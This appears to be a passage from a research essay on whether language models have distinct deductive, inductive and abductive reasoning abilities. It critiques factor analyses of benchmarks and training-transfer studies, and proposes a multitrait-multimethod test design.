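More data doesn't help if the benchmarks have this problem. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. So models have strengths that the general factor misses, but these strengths are specific to particular benchmarks. This analysis can't show whether two deduction benchmarks would share a factor.

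Haznitrama and colleagues also report a result that hints at a separate inductive ability. They gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which one has to find the rule behind a grid of shapes. Scores were almost unrelated to the average of the standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, which also requires finding rules in grids. However, the 0.87 comes from six models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored far above the others on both tests. Without it, the correlation is about 0.65 across five models, which could easily be chance. The grid format that both tests share might also explain the correlation.

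### How size can look like ability

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Model size can likewise make scores on different tests correlate. If size correlates at 0.9 with both a deduction test and an induction test, the two tests will correlate at 0.81 even if nothing else connects them. The "one shared ability" column above has the same number, so the correlations alone can't distinguish a shared ability from a shared cause of improvement.

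Krakauer lists other reasons to expect high correlations. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to be better at everything. The models also learn from overlapping text, and developers optimize for the same well-known benchmarks. Many of the models in large samples are also modified copies of a few originals, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so 4,000 models provide much less evidence than 4,000 people would.

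Kearns tried to remove the effect of size, measured as the number of parameters, from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the correlation. Some of the rest could come from the amount and quality of training, which parameter counts don't capture.

The number of factors also depends on technical choices. In the raw scores, Kearns found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. When the analysis took model size into account, there were three substantial factors instead, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns argues that the original factor mostly reflected model size. But the second analysis also rescaled the scores, stretching out differences near the bottom and top of the range, and rescaling alone gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The single large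 factor therefore seems to have split into three because of the rescaling.

The general factor may also be shrinking. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models have become more specialized. However, the earlier group has only eight models and the later group only four, which Krakauer agrees is too few to confirm a second factor. Newer models also score close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, so the remaining differences in those scores are mostly noise. Noise doesn't correlate across benchmarks, so it could also lower the first factor's share.

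Even a large and stable general factor wouldn't have to reflect a single ability inside the model. Krakauer mentions an old alternative explanation from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which each test draws on a sample of many small skills. Any two tests that share enough of these skills will correlate, so a general factor appears even without a general ability.

### Training one kind at a time

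Training experiments avoid many of these problems because they compare a model with its own earlier version. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on one kind of inference at a time. Each kind had one task, with no real-world content:

- Deduction: find truth values for a set of letters that make a long logical formula true.
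- Induction: continue a number sequence, such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. (Double, subtract 4, double, add 3, and repeat, so the next number is 106.)
- Abduction: given rules such as "if M or L, then B", work out which goals are reachable and which truth values of the known letters would make them true.

Two larger "teacher" models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, wrote the solutions that the small models learned from. Each kind of inference had 16 training runs, one for each combination of two small models, two teachers and four training methods.

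Cao and colleagues conclude that training on deduction transfers best to the other kinds of inference and training on abduction transfers worst. They looked at the runs in which training improved the kind of inference it targeted. Going by their results, there were 12 such runs for deduction and 11 each for induction and abduction. Deduction training also raised each of the other two scores in nine of its runs, and induction training did so in seven. Abduction training raised the deduction score in only four runs and the induction score in five.

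These counts don't show how large the gains were. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent after learning from Qwen3-30B, the stronger teacher. The ranges cover the four training methods.

| Trained on | Deduction test | Induction test | Abduction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 32 | 2 |
| Deduction | 39–70 | 32–40 | 3–8 |
| Induction | 24–35 | 64–78 | 2–6 |
| Abduction | 34–42 | 28–39 | 35–43 |

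Training on a task helped most on that same task. We would expect this if the kinds of inference were separate abilities, but also if the model had merely learned three unrelated tasks. Each test has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

In this table, training on abduction raises the deduction score from 14% to between 34% and 42% but barely changes the induction score. This is probably because the deductive and abductive tasks both require finding truth values that satisfy formulas, whereas the inductive task requires finding a number. If so, the transfer comes from the similarity of these two tasks and is weak evidence about deduction and abduction in general. Training on deduction improves abduction much less, perhaps because the abductive task also requires listing every solution.

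The labels don't fit the tasks well either. If a formula has several solutions, it doesn't entail any one of them, so finding one isn't strictly deduction. In the paper's example of abduction, the only rule that leads to B is "if M or L, then B", yet the first solution in the answer key makes both M and L false. Those values are compatible with B but don't explain it.

Another problem is that some of the apparent weakness of abduction training may come from bad training examples. Cao and colleagues discarded very short solutions but didn't check whether the rest were correct. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two teacher models, got only 16% of the abduction test questions right, compared with 33% for deduction and 55% for induction, so most of its abduction solutions were probably wrong. All four runs in which abduction training helped deduction used the other teacher, which scored 74% on abduction.

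The fairest check is whether training on one deduction task helps with another. Cao and colleagues tested their models on FOLIO, the human-written deduction questions. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the four training methods:

| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama teacher | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen teacher | Qwen3-8B, Llama teacher | Qwen3-8B, Qwen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
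| Deduction | 57.8 | 57.1 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Induction | 57.8 | 54.9 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| Abduction | 56.5 | 58.7 | 72.7 | 75.7 |

Deduction training clearly beats both other kinds only in the third column, where it mostly avoided the damage that the other training did. In the first and last columns, training on number sequences improved FOLIO results just as much. If the deduction task had trained a general ability to deduce, we would expect a bigger and more consistent advantage.

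The results on the abductive tests are similarly unstable. Cao and colleagues report that abduction training led to the worst results on True Detective, a set of long mystery puzzles. But with the Llama teacher, one of Qwen3-8B's abduction runs scored 47.8%, the highest of any run in the study, compared with 40.1% for the untrained model.

They acknowledge that testing each kind of inference with only one task is a limitation. It is a serious one for this question, because an effect of the kind of inference can't be told apart from an effect of the task.

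They took their questions from *Beyond 'Aha!'*, in which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each of the three tasks and then merged the models by combining their parameters. One specialist could often solve what another got wrong. This approach brought consistent gains in mathematics, programming and science for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The specialists' complementary errors suggest that they had learned different things, but models trained on any three different tasks would probably make different mistakes too. A useful control would be to merge three models, each trained on a different deduction task. If that merged model did as well as the original one, the gains would come from the variety of tasks rather than from the three kinds of inference.

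### A design that could settle it

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix needs several traits, each measured by several methods. Here the traits would be the kinds of inference, and the methods could be two answer formats, choosing from a list and writing an answer. The correlations below are invented to show what separate abilities would look like:

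| | Deduction, choose | Induction, choose | Abduction, choose | Deduction, write | Induction, write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, choose | 0.45 | | | | |
| Abduction, choose | 0.42 | 0.47 | | | |
| Deduction, write | **0.72** | 0.31 | 0.28 | | |
| Induction, write | 0.30 | **0.68** | 0.33 | 0.46 | |
| Abduction, write | 0.27 | 0.32 | **0.65** | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The numbers in bold are correlations between tests of the same kind of inference in two formats. They are higher than all the others, so a model's score on one deduction test predicts its score on the other deduction test better than it predicts its score on an induction test, even one with the same format. If the correlations between tests with the same format were the highest, the tests would mainly measure skill with the format. If all the correlations were around 0.7, a general ability or a common cause such as model size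 would be enough to explain them.

Researchers have used the matrix on language models, though for other traits. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) checked whether a model's extraversion score on one questionnaire agreed better with its extraversion score on another than with its scores for other traits. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using direct questions, paraphrases and other languages as the matrix's methods.

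A matrix for kinds of inference would need more than two formats. Arkoudas and Batzoglou already test deduction by having models write proofs, check them and fill in gaps. The other kinds could be tested by having models write, check and complete general rules or explanations. The questions also have to match in depth across the kinds, because Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on ProofGrid's shorter proofs but badly on the longer ones in the same format. The amount of knowledge the questions require has to match too.

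The choice of models matters as much as the choice of questions. The models should come from many families and vary in ability at any given size, and no test should be so easy that most models get nearly everything right. The analysis must also account for which models are related. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to 56 existing benchmarks, does this by resampling whole model families when it estimates uncertainty.

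The same matrix could guide an experiment that trains a model to choose deductive conclusions from a list, then tests it on writing deductive conclusions and on choosing inductive ones. If the model improved only at writing deductive conclusions, it would have learned something about deduction, whereas if it improved only at choosing inductive ones, it would have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.
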